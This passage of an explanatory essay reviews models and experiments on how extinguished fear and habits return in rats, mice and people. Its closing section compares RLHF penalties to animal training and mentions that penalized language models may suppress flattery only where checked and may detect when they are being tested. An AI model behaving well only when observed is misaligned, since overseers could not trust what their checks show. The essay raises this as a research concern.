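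The experimenter now moves the rat to room B, which starts at 0, and sounds the tone without shock. The rat predicts 0.8 and gets 0, so with a learning rate of 0.25 the tone and the room each lose 0.2. The tone falls to 0.6 and room B to −0.2. The next prediction is 0.4, and each loses another 0.1. The losses keep halving as the tone approaches 0.4 and the room approaches −0.4. At those values the rat expects no shock and gets none, so learning stops with half the tone's strength intact.

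If extinction takes place in room A instead, the tone and the room start with a combined strength of 1 and lose 0.5 each. The tone ends at 0.3 and room A at −0.3.

| Design | Strengths after extinction | Prediction in the test room |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | Tone 0.4, room A 0.2, room B −0.4 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| ABC | Tone 0.4, room A 0.2, room B −0.4 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |
| AAB | Tone 0.3, room A −0.3 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 |

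In every design, the prediction for the extinction room is 0. The order of the three tests agrees with most of the evidence on renewal.

This order depends entirely on how much strength room A gained in training. If training had left the tone at 1 and the room at 0, all three tests would give 0.5. If it had left both at 0.5, the results would be 0.75 for ABA, 0.25 for ABC and 0 for AAB. The model can fit both the experiments that find AAB renewal and those that don't, but only if the rats' expectations in the training room were weaker in the experiments that find it.

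The finding by Khoo and colleagues is harder to explain. They compared port entries during the sound with those just before it, which should remove the room's own contribution. In the example, this reduces the result in room A from 0.6 to 0.4, the same as in room C. Yet Khoo and colleagues found more than three times as much renewal after a return to room A as after a move to room C. The model could still be right if responding rises faster than the prediction does. Paskewitz and colleagues assume only that a larger prediction produces more fear, up to some maximum.

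The example also implies that further extinction has no effect once the rat has stopped expecting a shock. Bouton describes a 2001 experiment by Rauhut and colleagues in which 100 extinction trials left as much ABA renewal as 20 did. But very long extinction sometimes does reduce renewal, as Denniston and colleagues found in 2003, and the simple version of the model doesn't explain why.

### Why the rat can't expect less than nothing

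The example has so far avoided a problem with the original rule. When a rat sits in room B without the tone after extinction, the room is the only cue, so the predicted outcome equals the room's strength, −0.4. The actual outcome is 0, so the error is positive and, under the rule, the room's strength rises towards 0.

This would eventually destroy the memory. Once the room had lost its inhibition, the next tone would frighten the rat again. The absence of shock would then reduce the tone's associative strength further and make the room inhibitory again. With enough time in room B between tones, that strength would fall to 0.

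Paskewitz and colleagues prevent this by replacing any negative prediction with 0. A rat in room B without the tone then predicts no shock and receives none, so it learns nothing. The room stays at −0.4 and continues to protect the tone's remaining 0.4 from extinction. The change makes sense for shocks, since there can't be less than no shock.

It also has experimental support. In 1974 Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla trained rats with two safety signals, then repeatedly presented one of them alone. The two signals still reduced fear equally well. Polack, Laborda and Miller (2019), in *Extinction of a Pavlovian-conditioned inhibitor leads to stimulus-specific inhibition*, made a much stronger attempt to extinguish safety signals. They trained 72 rats with two danger signals, each with its own safety signal, then gave half the rats 300 presentations of each safety signal alone. Each safety signal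 still reduced fear of the danger signal it had originally accompanied, but became worse at reducing fear of the other one.

So a limit at zero is approximately right for rats, though it wrongly predicts that exposure will have no effect. A single strength for each safety signal also can't explain why the loss depended on which danger signal came with it. The results differ when an outcome can fall below zero. Polack and colleagues describe experiments in which people predicted a fictitious patient's hormone level, which could drop below its usual value. In that task, inhibitory cues presented alone lost their effect, as the original rule predicts.

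### Recovery when inhibition fades

Because exposure no longer weakens the room's inhibition, spontaneous recovery needs another cause. Paskewitz and colleagues make negative strengths shrink by a small fraction at every time step, while positive strengths stay the same. After extinction in room A, the tone's strength is 0.3 and the room's is −0.3. If the room's inhibition halves during a delay, the prediction becomes 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15, and some fear returns in that room. If both strengths faded at the same rate, they would still cancel and no fear would return.

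In the simulations, inhibition fades by 0.2 percent per step, so it takes about 350 steps to halve. Even after the inhibition is gone, the prediction in this example can't exceed 0.3, compared with 1 at the end of training. But Quirk's rats eventually froze as much as they had before extinction. The model can match this only if freezing reaches its maximum at a prediction well below 1.

The model explains reinstatement without a further assumption. Two shocks in room A without the tone would raise the room's value from −0.3 to 0.2 at the same learning rate of 0.25. The next tone would produce a prediction of 0.5.

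### Renewal without a safe room

In this model, ABC renewal can never exceed the inhibition in the extinction room. Extinction stops when the room's inhibition cancels the tone's remaining strength, so the two must then be equal. If renewal is strong, the extinction room should therefore also substantially reduce fear of other signals.

Bouton and King found strong renewal in a room that had no detectable effect on fear of a light. Polack, Laborda and Miller (2012), in *Extinction context as a conditioned inhibitor*, ran two experiments on whether a room could pass the two standard tests for inhibition, which are whether the room reduces fear of another danger signal and whether rats are slow to learn that the room itself now signals shock. The room became inhibitory under some conditions. The amount of time rats had spent there without the tone seemed to be critical, with less time making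 inhibition more likely.

Paskewitz and colleagues suggest that animals pay less attention to familiar things and so learn about them more slowly. Bouton and King's rats already knew room B, which might explain why it acquired too little inhibition to detect. But if the rats learned about the room slowly enough to hide its inhibition, renewal would also have been small. For example, if they learned about room B at a quarter of the rate they learned about the tone, the tone would fall to 0.16 and the room to −0.16, and only 0.16 would return in room C.

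The experiments that swapped the rooms in which two signals had been extinguished create a similar difficulty. If rooms B and C are equally inhibitory, swapping them should have no effect, yet fear returned. Paskewitz and colleagues can explain this result by treating each combination of signal and room as an additional cue. Extinction then gives the combination "tone in room B" a negative strength of its own, which is absent when the tone sounds in room C.

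With this correction, training in room A should also give strength to the combination "tone in room A", so fear should drop as soon as the tone sounds in room B. Bouton and King did not find this drop. Paskewitz and colleagues speculate that animals ignore combinations while a signal has a consistent meaning and start to notice them during extinction, when the signal by itself has become misleading. With that addition, their account comes close to Bouton's.

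### The room as a guide to two meanings

In Bouton's model, the room mainly helps the animal retrieve a memory. After extinction, the tone has two stored meanings, "shock" and "no shock", and the animal responds according to the one that the present context calls up. The animal stores "no shock" as an exception tied to the extinction room, so elsewhere it responds to the tone as a signal for shock.

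This explains how a room can control fear of the tone without being safe in itself. The room signals which meaning of the tone applies, but not the meaning of a light with a different history.

In this account, context can include moods, hormones, hunger and recent events as well as rooms. Ricker and Bouton (1996) showed the effect of recent events. After extinction, they mixed trials in which a signal led to food with trials in which it didn't. Rats responded strongly after a trial with food and weakly after one without, apparently because each trial reminded them of the period in their training when such trials had been common.

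Reminders of extinction are a more direct test of retrieval, and one also worked in people. In a study Bouton describes, Collins and Brandon (2002) repeatedly let social drinkers see and smell beer in a distinctive room until they salivated less and felt less urge to drink. In a different room, between 69 and 92 percent of the lost response returned. Less returned when the drinkers had the same unusual pencil and clipboard they had used during extinction.

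The pencil and clipboard may have reduced the response by retrieving the memory of extinction, or they may have become safety signals, which in the Rescorla-Wagner model subtract from the response directly. In 2001 Brooks and Bowker reported that a cue could prevent spontaneous recovery in animals even when it had been followed by the reinforcer. Such a cue should not be a safety signal, so this result favours retrieval.

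Bouton's account is less successful at explaining why renewal is stronger in some of the three designs than in others. If only the second meaning depends on the room, leaving the extinction room should have the same effect wherever the animal goes. Harris and colleagues found that fear of a signal did not depend on the training room before extinction but became more dependent on it afterwards. This could explain why ABA renewal is stronger than ABC renewal, because returning to room A helps the animal retrieve the first meaning. It doesn't explain why ABC renewal is often stronger than AAB renewal, since both tests take place in a room where the animal has learned nothing about the signal.

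The account has no equations, which makes it hard to say how much renewal it predicts or what result would refute it. Rajagopal and Polk (2024), in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*, turned some similar ideas into a simulation. In their model, the tone's link to shock doesn't change during extinction. Instead, the room becomes linked to a separate extinction memory, which can become active only when the tone is present. The room therefore can't reduce fear of a new signal, which matches what Bouton and King found.

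In Rajagopal and Polk's simulation, the links between rooms and memories fade with time, while the links between signals and shocks last. Each extinguished signal has its own extinction memory, so when two signals are tested together, the one extinguished earlier should recover more. Fading inhibition of the room alone can't produce that result. But Rajagopal and Polk get it by assuming from the start that extinction leaves the link between signal and shock intact. Their simulation shows how renewal could follow from two separate memories, but doesn't explain why the animal would form the second one.

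### Inferring a new situation

Latent-cause models assume that an animal groups its experiences by the hidden situations that seem to have produced them. Each situation is a latent cause, and the animal keeps separate associations for each one. A rat might attribute training to a situation in which shocks follow tones, and extinction to another in which they don't.

Samuel Gershman and his co-authors present a detailed version in *The computational nature of memory modification*. For a single tone, their learning rule amounts to

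w<sub>k</sub> ← w<sub>k</sub> + η × q<sub>k</sub> × (r − w<sub>k</sub>)

Here w<sub>k</sub> is the strength of the link between tone and shock in situation k, r is the actual outcome, and η is the learning rate. The rule adds q<sub>k</sub>, the probability the rat assigns to being in situation k. If the rat is certain it is in the old situation, q for that situation is 1 and the rule is essentially Rescorla and Wagner's. If it is certain it is in a new one, q for the old situation is 0 and the old link doesn't change, however many tones pass without a shock.

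Suppose the old link has a strength of 1 and the learning rate is 0.25. A tone without shock reduces the link by 0.225 if the rat thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is still in the old situation, but by only 0.005 if it thinks the chance is 2 percent.

The rat arrives at these probabilities through Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible a situation was beforehand with how well it explains what has just happened:

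P(situation | experience) ∝ P(experience | situation) × P(situation)

Before each trial, the model assigns a higher probability to situations that the rat has met often and recently, and a small probability to an entirely new one. In an invented example, the old situation starts out 20 times as likely as a new one. The shock would be absent on 1 in 100 trials in the old situation and on half the trials in a new one. When the shock fails to come, the relative weights are 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 for the old situation and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for a new one, so the rat gives the new situation a probability of about 71 percent. As more tones pass without shock, the rat also gains experience of the new situation, and the old link hardly changes.

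A prediction error therefore weakens the old link, but it is also evidence that the old link doesn't apply. A small error leaves little to correct, and the rat assigns a very large one to a new situation, so unlearning should be greatest for errors of intermediate size. The model also implies that more training can protect a memory from extinction, because a missing shock is then more surprising. This might help explain why Todd and colleagues found stronger renewal after longer training, although they studied lever pressing for food.

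Spontaneous recovery follows from a rule that gives each experience a weight of one divided by its age. The same rule could explain why recently learned responses recover more. Suppose a rat had one training trial two days ago and one extinction trial yesterday. Their weights are 0.5 and 1, so the training situation has a third of the total. Four weeks later, the weights are 1/30 and 1/29, and the training situation's share has risen to 49 percent. The rat is then much less sure that it is still in the safe situation.

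### Where latent-cause models have trouble

The same arithmetic implies that recovery should never be complete. Gershman and his co-authors acknowledge that a few experiments seem to show complete recovery, which their model would need something more to explain. Paskewitz and colleagues note that latent-cause models have difficulty with blocking, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule explains easily.

In these models, renewal depends on what the rat infers from the room. A return to room A makes the training situation more likely, so the models can explain ABA renewal. In the AAB design, the rat has experienced both situations in room A, so an unfamiliar room B gives it no clear reason to prefer the dangerous one. The models therefore easily explain experiments that find no AAB renewal, but less easily explain the lever-pressing experiments in which most rats showed it. An unfamiliar room C could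 also lead the rat to infer a third situation, in which it does not expect shock.

The models are flexible enough that a successful simulation can be weak evidence for them. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports an experiment, inspired by the latent-cause idea, in which shocks became rarer during extinction for some rats and more frequent for others. Only the first pattern prevented fear from returning. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original model could not reproduce this difference.

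They built a version that could, but it needed several extra assumptions. For example, their simulated rats keep track of uncertainty during a session, then settle on the single most likely explanation before the next session. Song and colleagues tuned the model's nine adjustable numbers to the results, but it still predicts only which group will freeze more, not by how much. The model also has no cue for the room, so it predicts that a reminder shock will bring back fear wherever it happens. Bouton's laboratory found that the shock had to occur in the test room.

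### Experiments that could separate the models

All three accounts explain why rats stop freezing, but they differ on what happens to the original link between the tone and the shock. In the worked example, extinction in a new room removes half of the tone's strength. Bouton's account doesn't require any loss. In latent-cause models, the loss depends on how surprising the missing shocks were, and these models predict that more of the link would disappear if experimenters could make the change less surprising.

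The simple Rescorla-Wagner model predicts no such benefit. In the example, the values of the tone and room A change by equal amounts on every trial, so the tone stays 0.6 above the room. When their values sum to zero, the tone is at 0.3 and the room at −0.3, whatever shocks the rat received along the way.

Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, tested the effect of surprise in six experiments. All the rats first learned to fear a tone paired with a shock of 0.8 milliamps. For some, the shock then fell to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps on successive days before it stopped, while for others it stopped at once, as in standard extinction. Across the experiments, 46 rats from the gradual groups and 47 from the standard groups froze about equally at the end of extinction, but the gradual rats froze less when tested two or three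 weeks later.

Individual experiments had about eight rats per group and were less consistent. Some showed a clear difference in spontaneous recovery, and others only in reinstatement. Controls in two of the experiments showed no benefit from giving rats the same weak shocks in an irregular order, or from dropping immediately to the weakest shock. The benefit therefore seems to come from the gradual change, as latent-cause models predict, rather than from mild shocks in general. Paskewitz and colleagues can explain a similar benefit from making shocks gradually rarer, but only by adding a rule for how attention moves between the tone and the room.

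The last two experiments contradicted a prediction of one latent-cause model. In Cochran and Cisler's *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, a change of room can alter the animal's beliefs about which known situation it is in, but cannot prompt it to infer a new one. The model therefore predicts that gradual extinction will work just as well in a different room or after a long delay. But when Kennedy and colleagues carried out extinction in a different room from training, or three weeks after it, rats given gradual extinction recovered more fear than rats given standard extinction.

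Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the move or the delay was surprising enough to make the rats infer a new situation even though the shock changed gradually. The weak shocks would then have become part of the new situation, leaving the rats with two situations in which the tone was dangerous. The simple Rescorla-Wagner model predicts no difference here either, because the tone would again end at the same strength after both treatments.

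## Attempts to make suppression last

If extinction depends on the room, the time and recent events, researchers can try to carry it out under a wider range of conditions, or reproduce some of the extinction conditions where the response might return. They can also try to weaken the original memory, which would leave less to return. Most of this research is aimed at exposure therapy, and the results are mixed.

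### Extinction in several rooms

If a rat hears a tone it fears without being harmed, but only in one room, it may learn only that the tone is harmless there. If it hears the tone safely in three rooms, a fourth is more likely to have features in common with a room where the tone was safe. Dunsmoor and colleagues add that changing rooms may stop any single room from becoming a safety signal. Such a signal would protect the fear from further extinction.

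*Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating* (Hammerman, Penna and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mice. On each of two days, the mice heard three tones in room A, each followed by a shock. They then had three daily sessions of 12 tones without shock. One group had all three sessions in room B, while the other moved from B to C to D. The rooms differed in walls, floor, smell and lighting.

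The groups froze equally at the start of extinction, but by the third session the mice that changed rooms froze less. This happened in two strains, one of them unusually sensitive to stress. In the sensitive strain, the move from B to C first brought some fear back, as renewal would predict, and the fear then fell sharply in D. The benefit also appeared in mice that had explored each room the day before, so it didn't depend on novelty. Silencing the upper part of the hippocampus before the second session, when the room first changed, removed the benefit but did not affect mice that stayed in B.

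Hammerman and colleagues then tested mice of the sensitive strain with four tones 2 days after extinction, and again after 30 days. They tested separate sets of mice in different rooms.

| Test rooms | Effect of several extinction rooms after 2 days | Effect after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Room A both times | None | None |
| Two new rooms | Less freezing | None |
| Room B, then a new room | Slightly less freezing (p = 0.0502) | Less freezing |

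In the mice tested in two new rooms, the difference between the groups had disappeared by 30 days because the single-room mice froze less than they had at 2 days and the others froze more. Hammerman and colleagues suggest that the early test gave the single-room mice some extinction in a second room, and so a little of the other group's treatment. The last row supports this, because those mice had no early test in a new room and the difference between the groups lasted.

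This doesn't explain why fear grew in the mice treated in several rooms. Hammerman and colleagues call the growth spontaneous recovery, yet they saw none in the mice tested first in room B. Four more tones in a familiar extinction room might have refreshed the memory of extinction, but the study had no group that could test this.

The treatment made no difference at either delay in room A, where the mice had learned to fear the tone. It also did not prevent reinstatement. After three shocks in room A, both groups froze equally when they heard the tone in room B.

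Earlier results were mixed too. Dunsmoor and colleagues cite experiments in which several extinction rooms reduced renewal, and one of their own in which virtual rooms reduced reinstatement in people. But the title of a 2006 paper by Bouton and co-workers says that the method "does not necessarily make extinction less vulnerable" to relapse. The results may differ partly because of where researchers ran the test. A 2012 experiment that found a benefit in people tested them in a new room (the ABC design), which is also where Hammerman's mice benefited.

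### More extinction, and longer gaps between sessions

Extra extinction delayed recovery in Pavlov's dogs but has done less to prevent renewal. Denniston and colleagues weakened renewal in 2003, but they used 800 extinction trials.

Another option is to increase how much the animal learns on each trial. In deepened extinction, the experimenter first extinguishes fear of a tone, then presents the tone together with a second feared signal, such as a light, again without shock. The two signals together predict more shock than the tone does alone, so the absence of shock is more surprising. Suppose the tone has a strength of 0.1 left, the light has 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.25. Alone, the tone would lose 0.025 on the next trial. With the light it loses 0.15, which takes it below zero. Dunsmoor and colleagues report that this procedure reduced renewal, spontaneous recovery, reinstatement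 and rapid reacquisition in animals. They caution that animals don't always add up the predictions of two signals, so the method may not work everywhere. In their own experiments, replacing the shock with an unexpected harmless sound also reduced the recovery of fear a day later, in both rats and people.

Spacing out extinction training is less straightforward. People usually remember vocabulary or facts for longer if they study in several sessions with gaps, and in *The impact of temporal distribution on fear extinction learning*, Ma, Kyuchukova and colleagues (2025) expected extinction to work the same way. They taught 120 volunteers that a blue lamp on a screen often ended in a shock and a yellow one never did. The next day, one group saw each lamp 16 times without shock in a single 20-minute session. Two other groups saw each lamp the same number of times, but with a break of 20 minutes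 or 3 hours in the middle. A control group saw each lamp only 8 times.

A day later, the groups did not differ in how much they sweated at the sight of the blue lamp. A week after extinction, only the group that had a single long session responded no more to the blue lamp than to the yellow one. This group also responded less to the blue lamp, relative to the yellow one, than the control group and the group with the 20-minute break did, but it did not differ clearly from the group with the 3-hour break. The statistical support is modest (p = 0.043 for the overall difference between groups), and the groups' ratings of fear did not differ. The result is therefore better evidence that a short break does not reliably help than that breaks do harm.

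Studies with longer gaps have tended to favour spacing. Ma and colleagues describe one in which people afraid of spiders had four exposures either in one day or over a week. The one-day group improved more at first, but a month later only the one-week group showed no return of fear towards an unfamiliar spider. People afraid of public speaking showed a similar pattern. Animals given two extinction sessions seven days apart learned no faster than those given sessions one day apart, but their extinction lasted better over the next four weeks. If time acts as a context, sessions on different days would have some of the advantages of sessions in different rooms, while a 20-minute break would change very little.

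In a large trial with severe anxiety patients, however, six sessions in two weeks and six weekly sessions both produced benefits that lasted six months, and fewer patients dropped out of the faster treatment. The spider and public-speaking studies still show why judging a treatment by how quickly fear falls is risky. Dunsmoor and colleagues note that the fall in fear within a session does not predict how well patients do later.

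### Occasional shocks or rewards during extinction

Some experimenters have deliberately presented the outcome during extinction, even though they wanted the animal to stop expecting it. One reason is that when reward later returns, it is a less clear sign that training has resumed. This is the usual explanation for why Woods and Bouton found slower relearning after extinction that included occasional pellets.

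The method may also help weaken the original association, as latent-cause models predict when the change from training to extinction is gradual. Dunsmoor and colleagues point out that rats given five shocks during extinction, at increasing intervals, later showed less spontaneous recovery and reinstatement than rats given none. Paskewitz and colleagues discuss a different arrangement, in which shocks occur during extinction but never with the tone. This reduced ABA renewal and slowed reacquisition. In their model, the extra shocks prevent the room from becoming a safety signal, so the tone has to lose more of its own strength before the rat stops expecting a shock.

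The success of these methods depends on how they are carried out. When Kennedy and colleagues carried out gradual extinction in a different room from training, or three weeks after training, the suppressed behaviour returned more strongly. Slower relearning gives only limited protection, because the animal still relearns if the old rewards continue.

### Taking a reminder of extinction along

Brooks and Bouton (1994) tried to help rats remember extinction in the room where they had learned the original response. A tone signalled food in room A for five days. The rats then had two days of extinction in room B, where a light sometimes came on shortly before the tone. Back in room A, they responded to the tone again, but less if the light came on first.

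Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa (2025), in *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, asked whether an extinction reminder works better if it has accompanied more of the extinction trials. They had 77 students read the files of invented restaurant customers and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each was to fall ill. For example, garlic always caused diarrhoea in one restaurant, and corn caused vomiting in the other. During extinction, the same foods in the same restaurants caused no illness. One group saw a neon picture of someone drinking juice on every extinction trial, and another saw it on 75 percent of them. The other two groups did not see it until the test.

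In the test, three groups saw each food in the other restaurant, where they had never rated it before. The neon picture was present for one food and absent for the other. A fourth group kept the original pairings and served as the baseline. Students who had seen the picture throughout extinction rated illness as less likely with the picture than without it, and their ratings with the picture did not differ detectably from the baseline. The other two groups that changed restaurants rated illness as more likely than the baseline group did, with or without the picture.

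Gámez and colleagues conclude that a reminder works only if it is strongly associated with extinction. But in direct comparisons, the full-reminder group did not differ significantly from the group that first saw the picture in the test (p = 0.077) or from the 75-percent group (p = 0.303). A clear effect in one group and none in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. The change of restaurant also raised ratings of the wrong illness, which the food had never caused. Some of the apparent renewal may therefore have been a general change in how students used the scale, unrelated to what they first learned.

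A weak association with extinction could still explain why reminders have done little for people with real fears. They have had modest effects or none in studies of public speaking and fear of spiders. In the public speaking study, the reminders were a pen, a neon-green clipboard and a white laboratory coat, but two of the three had also been present in other parts of the study. Reminders worked better in an earlier experiment with drinkers, where the pencil and clipboard had been present only during extinction.

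A reminder that is too powerful can also become a safety signal. If a patient comes to believe that the clipboard itself prevents harm, the feared object stays partly associated with harm. Brooks and Bouton reduced this risk by presenting the light on only some of the extinction trials and switching it off before the tone began. Their method conflicts with the advice to present the reminder on every trial. Gámez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether the neon picture worked as a reminder or as a safety signal.

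### A reminder just before extinction

A different kind of reminder is meant to change the original memory. When an animal recalls something, the memory may become unstable until the brain stores it again, a process called reconsolidation. In 2000 Karim Nader and colleagues reminded rats of a fear, then injected the amygdala with a drug that blocks production of the proteins needed to store memories. The rats later showed almost no fear. That drug is unsuitable for people, and trials of a safer one, the blood-pressure drug propranolol, have had mixed results.

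In 2009 Marie Monfils and colleagues used extinction in place of the drug. They played rats a single tone to remind them of the fear, then began ordinary extinction ten minutes later, while the memory was supposedly open to change. They reported that this prevented spontaneous recovery, renewal, reinstatement and rapid reacquisition. Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported in 2010 that the method also worked in people and the benefit was still detectable a year later.

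The treatment is ordinary extinction with a pause after the first presentation of the feared signal. In *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, one group saw the signal once, rested for ten minutes and then saw it another 10 times, while the comparison group waited ten minutes and then saw it 11 times. Dunsmoor and colleagues ask why the first trial of ordinary extinction doesn't open the memory to change in the same way, and there is no settled answer. One proposal is that the reminder must surprise the animal enough to make it revise the old memory, but not so much that it starts a new one.

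Some attempts to repeat the effect soon failed, in rats in 2010 and in people in 2012. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance* reports a later, larger repeat of one of the original human experiments, in which each person learned to fear two signals but received a reminder of only one. The researchers measured skin conductance in 68 people and pupil size in 66, compared with 18 people in the original. After extra shocks, fear of both signals returned, and neither measure showed any difference between the two signals.

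The researchers also found that the original conclusion rested on separate tests of each signal. The paper did not report a direct comparison between the signal with a reminder and the one without, a weakness it shares with the restaurant experiment. The original team had also excluded many participants for failing to learn or extinguish the fear, and those rules would have left only 22 of the 68 people in the skin-conductance analysis.

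The larger study had an 85 percent chance of detecting a treatment that cut the fear memory by half or more, so it could have missed a small benefit. But it should have easily detected the effect originally claimed, which was that fear did not return. The successful rat experiments remain unexplained. A brief pause may sometimes make a memory easier to change, but researchers can't yet predict when.

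### Rewarding something else

Parents, teachers and clinicians often try to replace a bad habit by rewarding a better one. The old behaviour usually stops while the rewards last, but it can return when they end. This return is called resurgence.

An experiment by Bouton and Trask, described by Trask and colleagues, shows both the effect and one likely cause. Rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, either grain or sugar. The experimenters then stopped those pellets and added a second lever that delivered the other kind, and the rats switched to it. In the test, neither lever produced anything, but some rats received free pellets.

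| Free pellets during the test | Pressing on the first lever |
|---|---|
| None | Returned |
| The kind earned on the second lever | Stayed low |
| The kind first earned on the first lever | Returned |

On the context account, the new pellets were part of the context in which the rats had learned to leave the first lever alone. When those pellets stopped, the context changed, and the rats pressed again. Resurgence is then a form of renewal in which the context that changes is the reward rather than the room. Shahan and Sweeney's rival model from 2011 treats any reward as a distraction that suppresses the first response, so it predicts that free pellets of either kind would have kept the rats from pressing. The rats had also had enough unrewarded presses to learn that the first lever no longer produced food, even with the second lever available. In a similar experiment, rats pressed the first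 lever an average of 597 times without reward in the first session of treatment alone.

Timothy Shahan and Andrew Craig later proposed that resurgence is an ordinary choice. The animal divides its time between options according to their past value, giving more weight to recent experience. Suppose pressing the first lever was rewarded on days 1 and 2, pressing the second was rewarded equally on days 3 and 4, and each day counts in proportion to one divided by its age. On day 5, the first lever has 28 percent of the total value. If neither lever produces a reward that day, the first lever's share rises to 35 percent on day 6, because the second has lost some of its advantage from being more recent. Both levers are losing value, so the rat soon turns to other activities, which would explain why resurgence is often brief.

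This theory explains why making the alternative worse in any way can bring the old behaviour back, but in its basic form it does not explain why the kind of pellet matters. It also predicts less resurgence after longer treatment. Trask and colleagues report equal amounts of resurgence after 4, 12 and 36 sessions on the second lever, though they say the length of treatment may matter more when that lever delivers rewards less often. In 2020 Shahan's laboratory revised the theory so that the presence or absence of rewards also acts as a signal, which brings it closer to the context account.

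If the rewards are part of the context, the animal should learn to withhold the old behaviour without them before treatment ends. Schepers and Bouton did this in 2015 by alternating sessions in which the second lever delivered pellets often with sessions in which it delivered none. These rats showed no resurgence, while rats that received the same average rate in every session did. Making pellets gradually rarer over eight sessions also eliminated resurgence, whereas starting with rare pellets and making them more frequent only reduced it. Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, note that the alternating method exposes a patient to long periods in which good behaviour goes unrewarded, which clinicians would like to keep short.

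Thinning the rewards can itself bring the old behaviour back. The rats sometimes pressed the first lever a little more as the pellets became rarer, and the problem seems greater in practice. According to *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding*, applied researchers have seen resurgence after up to 76 percent of such reductions. Even a brief return can injure a child who hurts himself when frustrated.

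Adding punishment might help, because it gives the animal a reason to avoid the old response that doesn't depend on the new reward. Kuroda, Gilroy and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of punishing target response during extinction on resurgence and renewal*, tried this with zebrafish that had learned a response for food. During treatment, some fish had extinction alone, while others also received a shock for the old response and gave it up faster. In the resurgence experiment, all the fish could earn food in another way during treatment. When food and shocks both stopped for the test, the old response returned less in the punished fish.

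In a second experiment, the fish received the same two treatments in a different setting and then returned to the original one. The punished fish showed more renewal than the others, but the two groups were responding at different rates by the end of treatment, so the increases are hard to compare. Kuroda and colleagues suggest that punishment changes what the fish learn about the alternative source of food, which affects resurgence but matters little when the whole setting changes. Broomer and Bouton later found about equal renewal in rats after punishment and extinction, so neither result suggests that punishment protects against renewal.

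### New places and the original place

A treatment can prevent fear from returning in an unfamiliar room and still fail in the room where the animal learned it.

| Treatment | Return in another room | Return in the original room |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction in several rooms | Reduced in mice after 2 days, with mixed results after 30 | Unchanged in mice |
| A reminder of extinction during the test | Possibly reduced in students | Reduced in rats |
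| Silencing the hippocampus before the test | Prevented in rats | Unchanged in some experiments and reduced in others |

The simple Rescorla-Wagner model does not predict this split. In the earlier worked example, extinction in room B left the tone with a strength of 0.4. Complete extinction in a second and third room would halve that twice more, to 0.1, so fear should fall by 0.3 wherever the rat hears the tone, including room A. The mice showed no such benefit in room A, although very high levels of freezing there could have hidden one.

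Bouton's account fits better. After extinction in several rooms, the animal remembers in more places that the tone is harmless, but room A still reminds it of the shock. A reminder can work there because it revives the memory of extinction, which competes with the memory of the shock. Trask and colleagues report the same effect with food. Rats received free pellets of a new kind during extinction in room B, and those pellets later reduced renewal in room A, while pellets of the original kind did not. The new pellets did not eliminate renewal, and the experimenters had to keep delivering them.

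## The argument from conditioned animals to penalized networks

A developer who penalizes a language model for flattery is in much the same position as an experimenter who shocks a rat for pressing a lever. The behaviour stops wherever they check for it, but it may return elsewhere. Several writers have looked to animal training for guidance, though they disagree about which kind of training is the best comparison.

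### Dogs, mice and breeders

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal article, briefly compares this to the operant (or instrumental) conditioning of a mouse in a maze.

*Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a neuroscientist with 20 years' experience training rats and mice, develops the comparison much further. The most relevant of its six lessons is about under-generalization. A dog that learns to sit during a class in the park can't tell whether the cue was the word, the park, the trainer or the treat in the trainer's hand, so it may not sit at home. Trainers deal with this by varying everything that shouldn't matter. The neuroscientist recommends doing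 the same for language models, with varied settings and deliberately misleading cues, and suspects that under-generalization is linked to some models' ability to detect when someone is testing them.

The post also has a lesson on "extinction", but there the word means the fading of wanted behaviour after the trainer stops enforcing it. For example, a puppy trained not to jump up at people starts jumping again when nobody enforces this at home. In the terms of the earlier experiments, jumping is the suppressed response that returns. The neuroscientist had assumed that language models keep learning from their users after release, and gave this lesson a lower priority after hearing that they generally don't.

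In a 2025 essay, Nicholas Andresen contrasts two ways to get a calm dog. Breeders can select the calmest animals for many generations until the aggression itself diminishes. A trainer can instead punish a dog for growling, but the dog may then bite without warning. Andresen thinks RLHF resembles the second method, so a penalized model may have learned only where not to show the penalized behaviour.

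This contrast depends on a division between what a dog inherits and what it learns. A network has no such division, because every stage of training changes the same weights (its adjustable values). Later training could therefore alter a network as deeply as breeding alters dogs, and some writers prefer breeding as the comparison. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano does so in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for training because developers, like breeders, can shape the process deliberately. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail at abilities far beyond it.

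Other supporters of the breeding comparison add that developers have an advantage over breeders, who have to wait for useful mutations. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts every weight in the direction that improves the score. But this also makes training more like learning in a brain. *the evolution argument sucks*, another LessWrong post, treats learning within a human lifetime as a closer match to training than evolution is, and experiments on language models as closer still.

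Breeding is a good comparison for how much control developers have over what they reward. It doesn't settle whether a penalized goal survives, because breeders can select only for what they see. If they keep the dogs that are calm in the kennel, those dogs may not be calm elsewhere.

### Penalties that apply only where someone notices

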